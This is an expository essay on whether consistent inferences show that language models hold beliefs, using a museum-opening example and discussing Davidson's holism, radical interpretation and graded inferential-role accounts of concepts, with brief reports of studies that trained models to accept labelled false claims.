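# Inferential Consistency as Evidence of Belief in Language Models

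## What a consistency test is and what it is meant to show

A consistency test checks whether a language model's answers and actions fit what follows from a belief attributed to it. People often do this informally with one another. If a woman tells her neighbour that the museum is closed on Mondays and then sets out to visit it on a Monday, the neighbour will wonder whether she meant what she said. AI researchers have turned this check into a method, but philosophers disagree about what a good result shows.

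A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. Its developers first train it on a huge amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After this stage the model continues text plausibly, but Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that it cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further, on sample exchanges and on people's rankings of its replies, until it answers questions. Many systems also give the model tools, so that it can run code or make a booking. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from the first stage of training that such a network only predicts text. Finding out what it has learned in order to predict well requires experiments, and a consistency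 test is one such experiment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief as, roughly, the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. Most beliefs are mundane, and people hold nearly all of them without thinking about them at the time. The content of a belief is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Someone else might hope or doubt the same thing, so attributing a belief means claiming both that the attitude is belief and that its content is that particular proposition. Beliefs can be tested for because, according to Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, believing a claim typically disposes one to act as if it were true and to treat it as true in any reasoning where it matters.

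### The procedure

Suppose a user asks a model about the museum in a small town, and the model answers that the museum is closed on Mondays. To find out whether the model believes this, a tester first writes down the proposition it might believe. She then works out what a believer would be expected to infer, say or do, given suitable background beliefs. She turns these consequences into questions and tasks that do not state the belief, puts them to the model, and scores how well its responses fit the belief.

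| Kind of consequence | Question or task | Response that fits | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Can visitors get into the museum on the first day of the working week? | No | Knowing the language |
| Negation | True or false: the museum is open on Mondays. | False | Knowing the language |
| Logical consequence | Is the museum open seven days a week? | No | Simple logic |
| Logical consequence | The museum is open today. Could today be Monday? | No | Simple logic |
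| Needs a background belief | Can a school class visit the museum on 19 October 2026? | No | The belief that this date is a Monday |
| Needs a background belief | On which weekday could decorators paint the galleries without getting in visitors' way? | Monday | The belief that staff can let decorators in on a closing day |
| Action | Plan a stay from Sunday to Tuesday for someone who wants to see the collection. | A museum visit on Sunday or Tuesday | The belief that nobody can see the collection while the museum is closed |
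| Action | Book a taxi for a museum visit, using a calendar that shows Monday and Thursday free. | A taxi on Thursday | The belief that the visitor wants to go inside |

A model could pass the rewording and negation tests with little more than a knowledge of synonyms, because both stay close to the original sentence. The negation test still catches a model that agrees with any statement put to it. Logical consequences are endless (if the museum is closed on Mondays, it is closed on Monday mornings, on wet Mondays and on Mondays in June), and nobody has gone through them all in advance. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but would assent to at once because they are easy to derive from what she already believes. A tester can only sample from such consequences, and how large the sample must be is disputed.

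Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran a test of this kind on models they had trained to accept false claims. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F; the true figure is 350°F. The researchers asked the models for the code of a smart oven and, without mentioning the baking temperature, about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each response fit the false claim or the true one better, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

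If the museum model plans a three-day stay without mentioning the museum, the plan fits the belief and its absence equally well. Counting it as a pass would overstate the model's consistency, and counting it as a failure would understate it. The tester can leave such responses out, but then her score describes only the responses that were evidence for or against the belief.

She must also decide whether to put all eight items in one conversation or each in a fresh one. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it uses to produce later ones. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much such context can affect a model's answers. They had two models reason about each case several times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a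 given case was associated with which piece of reasoning came before. Eight consistent answers in a single conversation might therefore reflect something that lasts only as long as that conversation, so consistent answers from separate conversations are better evidence about the model.

The main experiment in Smolin and Wilder's paper is a consistency test on a much larger scale, using degrees of belief between 0 and 1 instead of plain belief. It covered 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (a party game in which players hide their roles), and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case the model answered 16 prompts, judging how likely something was in three and making a decision in the other thirteen. The researchers then inferred a single number, the supposed degree of belief, from some of the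 answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

That experiment used decision theory to work out how a model should act given the probability it states. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the museum is closed next Monday and loses one point if it is open. If *p* is the probability that it is closed, the bet gains points on average when *pr* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(*r* + 1). At *r* = 4 the threshold is 20 per cent. A model that puts the probability at 60 per cent and declines the bet is inconsistent if it aims only to maximise its average winnings, but declining may be sensible if it is risk-averse. Smolin and Wilder found that models often required more confidence before acting when the prompt presented the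 decision as a bet. They note that risk aversion could explain this effect, which was largely absent in the strongest model.

### When the background belief is at fault

Few interesting consequences follow from one belief alone, and the proviso about average winnings is one example of this. In another example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and does not want to get wet.

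Now suppose the museum model replies that the school class is welcome on 19 October 2026. On a mechanical count this is a failure. But a believer gets to the right answer by way of the calendar:

- B: the museum is closed on Mondays.
- A: 19 October 2026 is a Monday.
- C: so the museum is closed on 19 October 2026.

A wrong answer about C is evidence that the model doesn't hold both A and B, but it doesn't show which belief is missing. A model that firmly believes B would give the same answer if it thought the date was a Tuesday. The tester can check by asking, in a fresh conversation, what day of the week 19 October 2026 is. If the model answers "Tuesday", its mistake about the date explains the wrong answer, which then gives no reason to doubt that it believes B. If it answers "Monday", a mistake about the date can't be the explanation, though the model may still have both beliefs and have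 failed to combine them.

In the same way, a model can pass the test without holding the belief being tested. If it believes the museum closes on Tuesdays and mistakes 19 October for a Tuesday, it will turn the class away.

False beliefs are also harder to test because it is often unclear what else a believer would have to change. Slocum and colleagues also worked with the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the true law is an inverse square). Someone who believed this might think that the year has a different length, or that some mechanism keeps it as it is. The researchers settled such questions beforehand by writing, for each claim, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it is true. Even in the museum example, the tester has to decide whether "closed" covers the café before she can score a suggestion of Monday lunch there.

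Background beliefs cannot excuse every failure, however. In an essay on whether language models have beliefs, Wilder points out that any behaviour makes sense if one attributes sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. A model that keeps sending tourists to the museum on Mondays might believe that tourists like visiting closed museums. His remedy is to ask which beliefs a rational agent ought to form in the circumstances and measure the behaviour against those. Smolin and Wilder build a restriction of this kind into their statistics. A single number could encode any behaviour if the rule leading from number to behaviour were complicated enough, so they allow only simple rules, on which a higher degree of belief always makes a given decision more likely. A tester with eight museum questions can, more simply, list the background beliefs before she starts and ask about each of them separately,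 so that she also tests any belief later used to excuse a failed item.

### Evidence, constitution and requirement

Suppose the model gets the eight items right and its background beliefs check out. Is this evidence that it believes the museum is closed on Mondays? Is being consistent in this way all there is to having the belief? Could a model have the belief without this consistency? People often treat these as one question, but they can have different answers. Dark windows, for example, are evidence that a museum is closed. But a closed museum may have its lights on for the cleaners, and being closed consists in not admitting visitors rather than in having dark windows.

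The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers normally treat acting as though a proposition is true as at least "pretty good prima facie evidence" of believing it. Even those who think belief is more than behaviour can accept this, as a doctor accepts a rash as evidence of an infection. A model's answers are weaker evidence if a model without the belief would be likely to give them too. Millière and Buckner urge caution because models sometimes succeed on test items that resemble their training text and then fail on trivial variations. A few positions rule out such evidence entirely. Eliminativists hold that nothing has beliefs, not even people, and some sceptics about language models consider it a category error to attribute beliefs to them.

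Philosophers disagree about constitution, the question of whether consistency is all there is to having the belief. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true. They answer yes, provided the consistency extends across the model's dispositions in general and not just eight test items. Interpretationists agree, because they hold that a system has the beliefs that best make sense of its behaviour as roughly rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of such views with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody has any idea what goes on in his head.

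Representationalists answer no. In their view, a model lacks the belief, however well it answers, unless it has an inner state that carries the content and guides behaviour. Functionalists define a belief by its typical causes as well as its effects, so they would want more than the table offers. All eight items test the belief's effects, and none tests how the model responds to evidence, for instance whether it stops turning visitors away on Mondays after reading a notice of new opening hours. Inferential role theorists answer yes to a narrower question, about content. They hold that a thought is about museums or Mondays because of the inferences that lead to and from it. On graded versions of this view, a thinker can have a concept to a greater or lesser degree.

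If consistency is part of what constitutes belief, it is also a requirement for belief, but the requirement is only for enough consistency, so a single mistake about the taxi does not rule out a belief. Donald Davidson derived the requirement from holism about belief, the view that a state is a belief with a given content only as part of a large pattern of other beliefs. On his view, a model that got nothing else right about museums or weekdays would have no belief to test about whether the museum is open on Mondays.

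Representationalists can more easily deny that belief requires inferential consistency. Jerry Fodor took beliefs to be something like sentences stored in the mind, and stored sentences can in principle exist independently of one another. He did require that a stored sentence have some use in inference and planning to count as a belief. Fragmentation, the view that one mind holds several bodies of belief, each used in some situations and not in others, weakens the requirement further. Mandelbaum and Ballarini explain that on such models a change to one belief need not change others, even logically related ones. The requirement can also be understood as normative. Nick Zangwill, for example, holds that someone who believes a proposition, and believes that it implies another, *should* believe the other. On this reading, a model that failed to do so would still be a believer, but one at fault.

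Smolin and Wilder distinguish evidence of belief from what constitutes belief. They claim that attributing beliefs predicts what capable models do, and they grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) are less careful about this distinction in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They trained a model to act on whatever claim appeared in a marked field of its prompt, and counted how often it did so without citing the prompt as its source. They write that when they say a model believes a fact, they mean that it behaves as if it does. Taken literally, this makes the behaviour sufficient for belief. But they also write that "behavior alone cannot prove that the model believes the fact", and they examine the model's internal activity for that reason. The first statement may be no more than a convention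 for reporting scores, but it affects how to read their results. On simple questions about claims the model had not seen in training, the score reached 0.86. Under the literal definition, the model believed those claims 86 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the score shows only how often the model gave signs of believing them, and whether it did believe them is still open.

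## Davidson's view that a belief needs a pattern of other beliefs

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) held that nothing can have just one belief. He argued for this in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). If he was right, the museum model's answers about school classes and taxis are part of what it takes to have the belief, as well as evidence of it. But he did not think consistent answers were enough. In "Turing's Test" (1990) he argued that a computer's typed answers are not by themselves evidence that it thinks, even if nobody can tell them from a person's.

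### The dog and the oak tree

Davidson takes his main example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple instead, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought that someone watching would almost certainly be right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which the oak happens to be, or that it went up the same tree as last time. He could not see what would settle this for the dog. For a person, such questions have answers. If a visitor believes that the cat is in the oak but has no idea how old the tree is, then "she believes the cat is in the oak" is true and "she believes the cat is in the oldest tree in sight" is false, though both sentences concern the same tree. Philosophers have long treated this sensitivity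 to wording as a mark of talk about beliefs.

Davidson argues that the dog must think of the oak in some way, even if we say only that the dog thinks, of that oak, that the cat went up it, and leave open how. If the dog thinks of the oak as a tree, it needs many general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He adds that nobody could draw up a fixed list of these beliefs, but that without many of this sort, nothing makes the dog's belief one about a tree, let alone an oak.

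The argument behind the story runs as follows:

1. A belief is the particular belief it is because of its content. Believing that the museum is closed on Mondays differs from believing that it is closed on Tuesdays.
2. A belief has its content because of its place among other beliefs.
3. So whoever has one belief has many.
4. So an observer cannot attribute one belief on its own. She commits herself to the rest of the pattern, and needs good reason to think that it exists.

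Davidson argues that a belief needs a pattern of other beliefs around it. Some of these are general (cats can climb), some are particular (the cat that ran past a moment ago is still nearby), and others are logical. He argues that a thought with different logical relations would be a different thought, so nobody can be completely incoherent. Most of the surrounding beliefs must also be true. In "Thought and Talk" he had written that a person must have endless true beliefs about a subject before they can have any belief about it, even a false one. He still allows for a lot of irrationality, which he regards as a breakdown in something that reasons rather than a mere lack of reason.

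The model must therefore answer many questions about museums and weekdays correctly, but a tester cannot name any single question that it must answer correctly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief reports that several philosophers have defended the dog as a believer by pointing out that it understands things about trees that people neglect, such as how they smell and how to mark territory with them. People also seem to have beliefs about things they know very little about. Someone who knows no chemistry can believe that boron is a chemical element and know almost nothing else about boron. Davidson could say that she still knows a good deal about substances, and about experts who could tell her more. That seems right, but it means that the supporting beliefs may be only distantly related to the belief they support, and a tester who asks only about boron will miss them.

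### Some other beliefs, or very many?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the step from needing some other beliefs to needing many in *Holism* (1992). They call a property anatomic if nothing can have it unless at least one other thing has it too. Being a sibling is anatomic, since Anna cannot be a sibling unless somebody else is one, but one brother is enough. Belief might be like that. If every belief requires some other belief, two beliefs that require each other satisfy the condition, so it allows a mind with only those two.

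Holists often argue that if a belief requires some other beliefs, it requires many. They rely on W. V. Quine, who denied that there is a principled line between statements that are true by their meaning alone and statements that are true partly because of the facts. Suppose that thinking about trees requires some beliefs about trees. If no principle separates the required beliefs from the rest, it seems to require all of them, or at least a great many. Fodor and Lepore object that the premise that some beliefs are required has two readings. It may mean that a thinker needs some beliefs about trees, no matter which. Then no particular beliefs are required, so there are none to separate from the rest, and the argument fails. Or it may mean that everyone who thinks about trees must have certain particular beliefs. The argument then avoids that problem, but anyone who doubts holism has no reason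 to grant the premise.

Davidson says there is no list of required beliefs, so he has to take the premise in the weaker way and find another argument that a belief requires many others. His discussion of the dog suggests one. Suppose a mind has just two beliefs, which an observer would like to report as "the museum is closed on Mondays" and "the museum has a door". Nothing about this pair makes them beliefs about a museum rather than a bank. Adding the belief that people go there to look at old objects rules out the bank but not an antiques shop, and adding the belief that nothing there is for sale rules out the shop. The first belief might have been about very many things, so it takes many other beliefs to narrow it down, though no particular one of them is indispensable.

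This is a decent reply, but it works only if surrounding beliefs are what narrow down a belief's content. An atomist, who holds that the content of a belief does not generally depend on related beliefs, can say that something else narrows it down, such as a causal connection between museums and a state in the thinker's head. Byrne (2021) sets out an account of this kind, based on Fodor's work, in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*. On that account, having the concept *dog* requires only believing something about dogs as such, even that they are Martian robots.

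The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another defence of holism. Ani and Sanjay both say that salmon are fish, but Ani thinks that whales are fish too. It seems natural to say that they agree about salmon. Ani's opinions then gradually change until she believes that a fish is any earthly animal in regular contact with Martians, and that the only such animals are salmon, whales, leopards and banana slugs. By then she plainly does not share Sanjay's belief when she says "salmon are fish", but picking an exact point at which she stopped sharing it would be artificial. The case supports the claims that surrounding beliefs affect a belief's content and that two people's beliefs can be more or less alike. It cannot show that a mind needs many beliefs to have any, because Ani has many throughout.

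Fodor and Lepore's objection therefore leaves Davidson with a weaker conclusion than he wanted. He has good reason to say that a belief requires other beliefs. He also has some reason to say that it requires many of them, if only other beliefs determine what it is about.

### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

Davidson also argued from radical interpretation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains as the task of working out what a speaker means and believes with no prior knowledge of either. He wanted to lay out what an interpreter would have to know, and did not claim that people carry out this task in their heads when they talk.

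In "Radical Interpretation", Davidson describes a German called Kurt who holds the sentence "Es regnet" true while it is raining near him. Davidson allows that an interpreter might recognise that Kurt holds the sentence true before she knows what it means. But Kurt holds it true because of both what it means and what he believes about the weather, so she cannot work out either from this observation alone. The sentence could mean that it is raining, in which case he believes that it is raining, or it could mean that the sun is shining, in which case he is mistaken about the weather.

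She gets further by adopting the principle of charity, which means assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly coherent and mostly true by the interpreter's own standards. If Kurt and his neighbours hold "Es regnet" true when it rains and not otherwise, she takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. She then tests this reading against other sentences and adjusts the meanings and beliefs she attributes to the speakers until they fit together.

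Charity combines two assumptions, one about how beliefs fit with one another and one about how they fit the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these coherence and correspondence. In the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever in the surroundings causes it. A consistency test on a language model relies mainly on coherence, because the tester often cannot see what in the model's surroundings prompted its replies, or whether anything did.

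### Does charity make the test circular?

Davidson was not troubled by explaining belief through meaning and meaning through belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he thought concepts such as truth and meaning were too basic to define in simpler terms. If he was right, the circular explanation is not a fault. Circular evidence is a different matter. If an interpreter treats every incoherence as a sign that she has misread the speaker, she will keep revising her readings until the speaker comes out coherent, and she can hardly then claim to have discovered that coherence.

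Suppose the museum model describes the museum as closed on Mondays but a school class as welcome on Monday 19 October. An interpreter determined to make sense of this can interpret "closed" as "closed to individual visitors". If the model then sends an individual visitor there on a Monday, the interpreter can reinterpret "visitor" as well.

People have been this generous to machines before. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* ("Language, Thought and Turing"), recounts the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, at which judges conversed with hidden people and programs. PC Therapist, a program to which Joseph Weintraub had given a whimsical manner, convinced five of the ten judges that it was human, even though it could not keep up a coherent conversation.

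The usual reply is that an interpreter assumes coherence but cannot guarantee it. How much she must reinterpret to keep a subject consistent depends on the subject, so she has to find out. The form Davidson gave to a theory of meaning supports this reply. Such a theory uses a finite number of rules for words to derive, for each of infinitely many sentences, a statement of when that sentence is true, such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". To reinterpret one awkward sentence, an interpreter therefore has to change the rule for a word, which also changes the meaning of every other sentence containing that word.

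Suppose she decides that "Monday" is the model's word for Tuesday. Then the model believes that the museum is closed on Tuesdays, and it is right to let the class in on a Monday. But the model also says that Monday is the day after Sunday, so she must reinterpret "Sunday" as well, and eventually the names of all seven days. Now when the model says that most offices close on Saturdays and Sundays, it expresses the belief that they close on Sundays and Mondays. Her reinterpretation has given the model several new false beliefs, which she can't attribute to it under the principle of charity either.

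A limited set of rules has to fit a very large number of answers, and most imaginable sets of answers would fit no acceptable set of rules. Nobody could interpret a program that strings words together at random. So if the museum model's replies are consistent when the tester takes its words in their ordinary English senses, the result is informative, because the replies could have been inconsistent. As with background beliefs, she should decide how to read the model's words before the test, and any reading she changes afterwards should count against the model's score.

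How far this applies depends on what she wants to establish. If she already has grounds for treating the model as a believer and wants to know whether it believes that the museum closes on Mondays or on Tuesdays, there is no vicious circle. Charity favours coherence in general, so it gives her no reason to attribute one of these beliefs rather than the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any single attribution can always be revised, and only the principle itself cannot.

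The reply is less helpful if she wants to know whether the model believes anything at all. Answers that need little reinterpretation make sense in English, but so does a recording of a museum guide, and nobody thinks the recording believes anything. There is also no agreed amount of reinterpretation at which an interpreter should give up, because nobody has stated the principle of charity precisely.

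Some critics object to Davidson's method, which was to "adopt the stance of a radical interpreter when asking about the nature of belief" (quoted in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*). He concluded that believers must be coherent because interpreters need to find coherence. This does not follow, just as an astronomer's need for light to find a star does not mean that every star is bright enough for her to see. A badly incoherent believer might be impossible to interpret and still have beliefs. To rule this out, Davidson needs the argument about the dog, which concerns what gives a belief its content and does not depend on what anyone can find out.

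### Surprise, error and a second speaker

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that if having mental states just means being interpretable as having them, then AI systems have too many. Davidson had raised a similar worry in "Rational Animals", where he imagines an onlooker whose best explanation of a heat-seeking missile's movements is that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by turning as it did. Davidson says the onlooker may be justified but is wrong. The missile moves that way because people with this desire and these beliefs designed it to, and it can do far too little to count as a thinker.

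A sceptic about language models might use the first half of this explanation and say that the model's answers about museums are consistent because the people who wrote the training text had consistent beliefs about museums. The second half applies less well. The makers' beliefs more easily explain all of a machine's behaviour when that behaviour is narrow, and a missile can only chase aeroplanes, whereas the museum model can draw up a timetable, translate it and then explain why the class should come on Wednesday.

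Davidson also argues that a believer must have the concept of belief, and with it the idea of a world that is as it is whatever anyone believes. His argument relies on surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, he has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what turned out to be so, not just change his belief. He must therefore have a belief about his earlier belief, namely that it was false. Davidson claims that nobody can have the stock of beliefs that any belief requires without being open to surprises of this kind.

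Davidson discusses a case that the philosopher Donald Weiss put forward against Malcolm. Arthur is a sort of superdog from another planet who lives alone on earth and has no language. He finds a shiny metal, heats it in his fire and tries to hammer it into shape, but it will not bend. He paces about and sits still for a quarter of an hour. Then he jumps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur reflects on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that if Arthur was surprised, he has beliefs. But he doubts whether the behaviour shows surprise, because a creature can learn, generalise and change its ways without distinguishing between what it believed and what is true.

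Davidson thinks that communicating in language would show that a creature makes this distinction, because people who disagree must be considering the same proposition and share an idea of what it is for it to be true or false. He also wanted to prove that only communication could give a creature this idea, but he admits that he did not know how. Instead, he offers a comparison with surveying. Someone who stays in one spot can tell which direction a tree is in but not how far away it is. With a second viewpoint, she can work out the distance. Similarly, in what Davidson calls triangulation, two creatures that respond to the same object and to each other can fix what their thoughts are about, with language as the baseline between them.

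This last part of his argument is the weakest, as he acknowledges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, according to many developmental psychologists, children do not recognise that beliefs can be false until at least age three, though other studies conflict with this. If those psychologists are right, Davidson has to accept the awkward conclusion that two-year-olds have no beliefs.

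In *Language Without Propositions*, a paper that has not been peer reviewed, Mácha (2026) argues that language models lack the idea of being wrong. He attributes hallucination, a model's habit of stating invented claims as fact, to the lack of any internal representation of propositions as things that can be true or false. Training rewards a plausible continuation whether or not it is true. Mácha writes that a model has no concept of truth, unlike a human bullshitter, who understands that standard and ignores it.

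If this were so, a model would fail Davidson's condition. But Mácha infers what the network has learned from what training rewards, and Millière and Buckner warn against that inference. Hallucination by itself doesn't undermine the attribution of beliefs either. A model that invents the year a museum opened is making a mistake against a background of truths about museums, openings and years, which is how Davidson thinks all mistakes work. The attribution would be in doubt if the errors spread to the ordinary truths that give "museum" its meaning. Mácha's proposed remedy is to represent simple propositions one by one in the model's basic layer of vectors (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens). On Davidson's view, an item stored there would still need many others around it to have any content.

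A tester can at least look for the behaviour by telling the model that the notice on the museum door says Tuesday, then checking whether it withdraws its earlier answer, corrects the plans that relied on that answer and keeps the rest. Those would be the right responses to discovering an error, but Davidson would still ask what the model means by "I was wrong".

### What typed answers leave out

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to tell which is which. In "Turing's Test" Davidson objects that a computer thinks only if it means something by its answers. The interrogator can see that the words come in a sensible order, but she has no evidence that they mean anything to the machine. For that, she would need to observe what in their shared world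 causes its responses. Davidson's objection is that the test gives her too little outward evidence, not that it relies on such evidence.

In the shifted week, the model's names for the days all move by one, and so does everything it says about them, so no contradiction follows. The shifted reading is bad because it makes many of the model's beliefs false. But they are false only if the model is talking about the same week as the rest of us, and its typed answers cannot establish this. A model that passed every inferential test would have the right pattern among its sentences, but on Davidson's view it might still lack the connections to actual museums and Mondays that would make those sentences about anything.

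Davidson argued that we could have no grounds for calling something a language if we could not translate it into ours, and that interpreting speakers means finding them largely in agreement with us about a shared world. On his view, a model could not have coherent beliefs about a world made of text and closed to everyone else. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* draws on Davidson to dispute Beatrice Fazi's claim that language models synthesise coherent, self-enclosed worlds.

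In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers takes up radical interpretation as a programme for AI. He observes that Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour. In a rival version by the philosopher David Lewis, the interpreter may use all the physical facts about a subject to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis's version therefore suits researchers who study the internal mechanisms of neural networks. It also eases the worry about charity, since an interpreter who has to account for the mechanism as well as the answers has less freedom to invent excuses for the subject. Mácha objects that Chalmers plays down how common hallucination is, and that further training can alter the internal structures Chalmers relies on. For Davidson, however, even a complete account of the mechanism would omit the subject's surroundings, which he also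 found missing from Turing's game.

Current systems often have more than typed messages to work with. If the museum model has a clock, an observer can check whether it writes "today is Monday" on Mondays, and a match would by itself be evidence against the shifted week. With a camera at the museum door, she can look at the shutters herself and check whether the model reports "closed" when they are down. If she can also point, disagree and be corrected in turn, all the parts of Davidson's triangle are present, because two parties are responding to the same object and to each other. A chat about museums in general has no such object. Akoğlan concludes that language models still do not overcome Davidson's objection. He calls for ways of assessing machines that take account of interaction and context, which a test with a clock and a camera would begin to do.

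Inferential consistency would not satisfy Davidson completely, because he also required a believer to have interacted with other speakers and with things. His best-known illustration, from 1987, is Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson's body and happens to turn a dead tree into an exact replica of him. Swampman talks and reasons just as Davidson did. Davidson denies that Swampman has thoughts or means anything by his words, because Swampman has never encountered any of the people or things he seems to talk about.

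A language model does have a history, since people rank its replies in training and some models learn from photographs as well as text. But other people took those photographs and wrote those texts, and Davidson's critics and followers would dispute whether this history amounts to the model's own dealings with museums. Davidson does not say how much history is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to regret the Swampman example, which he never developed. Readers who think that Swampman would have beliefs from his first morning can drop the requirement of a history and keep the requirement of a shared world. A model with a camera would then be much closer to meeting the conditions for belief. In "Rational Animals", Davidson did not try to settle which creatures are rational, or whether the only thing that keeps computers from being rational is how they came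 into existence.

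## Having a concept by degrees: graded inferential role accounts

A three-year-old can repeat her father's statement that the museum is closed on Mondays. If she has no idea what a Monday is, most philosophers would deny that she believes what he believes. They hold that a thinker can believe a proposition only if she has the concepts in it, which here include those of a museum and of Monday. Gareth Evans gave a reason for this in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that the museum is closed, and who can also think about the library, can think that the library is closed, because her thoughts have reusable parts, and concepts are those parts. Robert Stalnaker, an exception, can do without the requirement because he treats the content of a belief as a set of possible situations, which has no such parts.

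To find out whether the museum model believes that the museum is closed on Mondays, then, a tester needs to know what it takes to have the concept of a Monday. According to inferential role accounts, a thinker has to draw the right inferences, such as from "today is Monday" to "tomorrow is Tuesday". Davidson did not list the other beliefs that a belief requires, but inferential role theorists try to say which inferences matter for each concept.

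### Concepts and inferences

Wilfrid Sellars argued in "Inference and Meaning" (1953) that it is correct to infer "the streets will be wet" from "it is raining" without adding the premise that streets get wet whenever it rains. Logicians usually treat the inference as a shortened argument that leaves this premise out. Sellars called such inferences material, and held that they help to give words like "rain" their meaning.

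Later philosophers disagreed about how far a concept's role extends. Gilbert Harman included perception and action as well as inference, so people also use their concept of rain when they see drops on the window and fetch an umbrella. Ned Block, in "Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology" (1986), divided meaning into a role inside the head and a relation between words and the world. On Harman's account, a model that has only processed text could have at most part of the concept of rain. On Block's, the model's word "rain" might have the right internal role but lack the relation to actual rain.

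Christopher Peacocke made the idea more exact in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). He used possession conditions to specify what a thinker must do to have a given concept. To have the concept of conjunction, she must find three inferences compelling because of their form, without deriving them from anything else: from "p" and "q" together to "p and q", from "p and q" to "p", and from "p and q" to "q". The conditions for concepts such as *red* also involve experience.

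In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom describes a parrot that squawks "That's red" when it sees something red, as reliably as a person would. But a person can also infer that the thing is coloured and isn't green, knows that scarlet is a shade of red, and can give reasons for the report if challenged. The parrot can do none of this, so in Brandom's view it makes the noise without having the concept. By contrast, a museum's language model with no camera can say a great deal about what follows from something being red, but has never responded to a red thing.

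### Scoring a partial grasp

On Peacocke's account, a thinker either meets the conditions for having a concept or lacks it entirely. That works well for *and*, which has only a few basic inferences, but less well for *Monday*. A child may learn that Monday is a nursery day, later that it comes after Sunday, and later still that it comes every seven days. It would be odd to say that she got the concept at any one of these steps. On a graded account, how fully she has the concept depends on how much of its inferential role she has mastered. Stephen Stich's Mrs T seems to go through the same process in reverse, since as her memory fails she gradually loses the ability to draw the usual conclusions from her remark about an assassination.

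Tyler Burge described a useful test case in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). A man has had arthritis for years and has many ordinary beliefs about it. He knows that it stiffens joints, that there are several kinds, and that liver cancer is worse. He tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, accepts the correction and asks what else could be wrong with his leg.

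A simple formula shows how a graded account could treat him. Suppose a concept's role consists of *n* inferences. Each gets a weight *w* for its importance, and *s* is 1 if the subject draws that inference on suitable occasions and 0 if he does not. His degree of possession *D* is then the weighted share of the inferences that he draws:

*D* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

This is only an illustration. None of these philosophers proposed the formula, and both the list and the weights below are made up.

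| Inference | Weight | Does the patient draw it? |
|---|---|---|
| She has arthritis, so she has an illness. | 2 | Yes |
| She has arthritis, so her joints are probably stiff or sore. | 3 | Yes |
| She has arthritis, so she has one of its several kinds. | 1 | Yes |
| She has arthritis and he has liver cancer, so he is worse off. | 1 | Yes |
| Her arthritis is in this part of her body, so this part is a joint. | 3 | No |

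The patient scores 0.7 because he misses only the inference about joints, which has 3 of the 10 points of weight. If all the inferences had equal weight, he would score 0.8. If the inference about joints had a weight of 6 instead of 3, he would score 7/13, or about 0.54. If that inference is essential, as an all-or-nothing account might hold, he lacks the concept altogether.

His score measures how much he understands, unlike the degrees of belief in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. He may be quite certain that he has arthritis while scoring only 0.7 for his understanding of what that involves.

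The list also needs some inferences that a competent thinker would reject, such as the one from "she has arthritis" to "she is infectious". Without them, someone who accepted every inference would score 1.

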